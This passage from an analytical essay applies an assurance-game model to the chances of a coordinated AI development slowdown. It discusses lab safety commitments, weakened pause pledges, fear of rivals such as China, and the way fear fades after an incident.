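| Delayed its next main training run by at least six weeks | Anthropic | Temporary |
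| Signed the White House accord | Six companies | None |

Only the White House accord bound several companies at once, and it didn't limit speed. The companies took the other steps separately, without making them conditional on what rivals did. So fear had changed behaviour a little but had not yet produced a joint slowdown. On 2 December, Axios was still reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded on the same day for strict limits (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

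The Paper, a Chinese news outlet, reported in September that Anthropic had agreed to computing deals worth $517 billion over the previous 11 months. These deals give Anthropic a lot to lose if a slowdown hurts its revenue. They don't contradict Amodei's plan, though, because a company can use that capacity to serve customers instead of racing.

Safety pledges have a more discouraging history. In July 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the breach, the Future of Life Institute published its latest AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

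Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents. Anthropic came first with a C+. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and chose reviewers who share its concerns, so the grades are probably somewhat harsh. The finding about weakened written promises looks fairly solid, though, because changes to a written promise are easier to check than whether a company deserves a C.

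The retreat was from earlier promises to stop at a dangerous point. It came before the September commitments, so it doesn't show that companies broke those. The earlier promises depended on each company defining its own thresholds and being willing to stop while others continued. The students who faced a vague threshold also promised much more than they gave, with far less money at stake.

### Fear of a rival

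Fear can also speed up the race if the parties fear each other more than the technology. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks.

In the assurance game, suppose that a party that tests while somebody else rushes loses a further *R* because a rival pulls ahead. Testing is then the better choice only if

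*P* ≥ (1 + *R*)/(*D* + *R*).

If *D* is 5 and nobody fears a rival, a party needs 20% confidence that all the others will test. If *R* is also 5, it needs 60%, and if *R* is 15, it needs 80%. With ten parties, those thresholds require 84%, 94% and 98% confidence in each of the others.

When both fears are large, the confidence needed is roughly the fear of losing to the rival as a share of the two fears combined. This weakens the hope that AI will eventually become frightening enough to force an agreement, because more powerful AI would make both an accident and losing the race worse. If both fears grew tenfold from 5 to 50, the confidence needed would fall only from 60% to 51%.

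Trump's statements suggest a high *R* and a very low *D*. On 13 September, he said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics were raising "things that won't happen", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day, he denied downplaying the risk but alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026). If *D* is below 1, the formula requires more than 100% confidence, so even proof that China was slowing down would not be enough. Trump also argued that winning would help the United States deal with the risks, and people who believe this have another reason to hurry if they fear the technology.

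Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, seemed to have both fears. He wanted guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away", but also thought that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. Evidence that China would keep to an agreement could matter a lot to a politician like him.

After the letter, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. That is a fair question if only American companies slow down, but it's less clear that China was the more reluctant government. Gold (2026) contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's position in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*. The notification channel the two governments agreed on in September suggests that both feared AI incidents enough to take a small step.

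Each side may also mistake the other's fear of AI for hostility. The Chinese view that American calls for a slowdown are meant to contain China has spread through Russian state media, in Sputnik International's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). An official in Beijing who accepts this view would see a proposed slowdown as another reason to race.

### When people stop believing the warnings

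The experiment with uncertain losses suggests that the parties don't have to agree about how bad a catastrophe would be. But each has to take the danger seriously. If each party has an independent 10% chance of dismissing it, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two parties, 41% with five and 65% with ten. If an agreement needs everyone, a single known sceptic also gives the others a reason to give up.

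Warnings from AI companies are easy to dismiss because the companies might profit from being believed. The Paper quotes the investor Michael Burry, who argued that a slowdown would protect incumbents from competitors who are catching up quickly, and that calling a product dangerously powerful is good publicity before a company goes public. By late October, Curi (2026) was reporting in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and that politicians had come to see them as a political liability. Giving something up, as Anthropic did by delaying a training run for six weeks, is more persuasive than another essay, but that delay is a small sacrifice for a company that fears a catastrophe.

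Fear can also fade because an agreement is working. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* points out that most models treat countries' perception of a risk as fixed, though it is likely to change as their policies do. Suppose an incident raises a party's expected loss from rushing to 5, and this estimate halves with every six quiet months. If the party fears no rival, the confidence it needs in the others rises from 20% to 40% after six months and 80% after a year. After about 14 months, no amount of confidence is enough. With many parties, the agreement may last only until the party whose fear fades fastest is no longer afraid enough to keep to it.

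*Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) models a similar feedback between risk, cost and cooperation. In its model, it is always possible for everyone to end up free riding, but people can also keep cooperating when the risk is low if the cost of cooperating is very low. This suggests that low-cost measures such as incident reporting and outside evaluators could continue after fear fades, while a long pause probably could not.

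Talking may slow the decline. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which players did better when they could tell each other how they felt about the game and where they thought it was heading. Committed free riders ignored these messages, but willing players persevered longer when the group fell behind. The researchers suggest that climate negotiators may achieve more by using existing goodwill than by trying to persuade sceptics. For AI, that would favour working with the labs that signed up in September over trying to persuade Zuckerberg, at least until Meta catches up with them.

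Another large incident could frighten many parties at once. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that significant AI safety laws or global cooperation were unlikely before major incidents. The July breach was evidently not major enough to change minds in the White House. If a worse one is, governments may have only months to act before the fear fades. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade restrictions like those in the ozone treaty over relying on fear alone. A frightened government would probably accept such restrictions more readily than a calm one.
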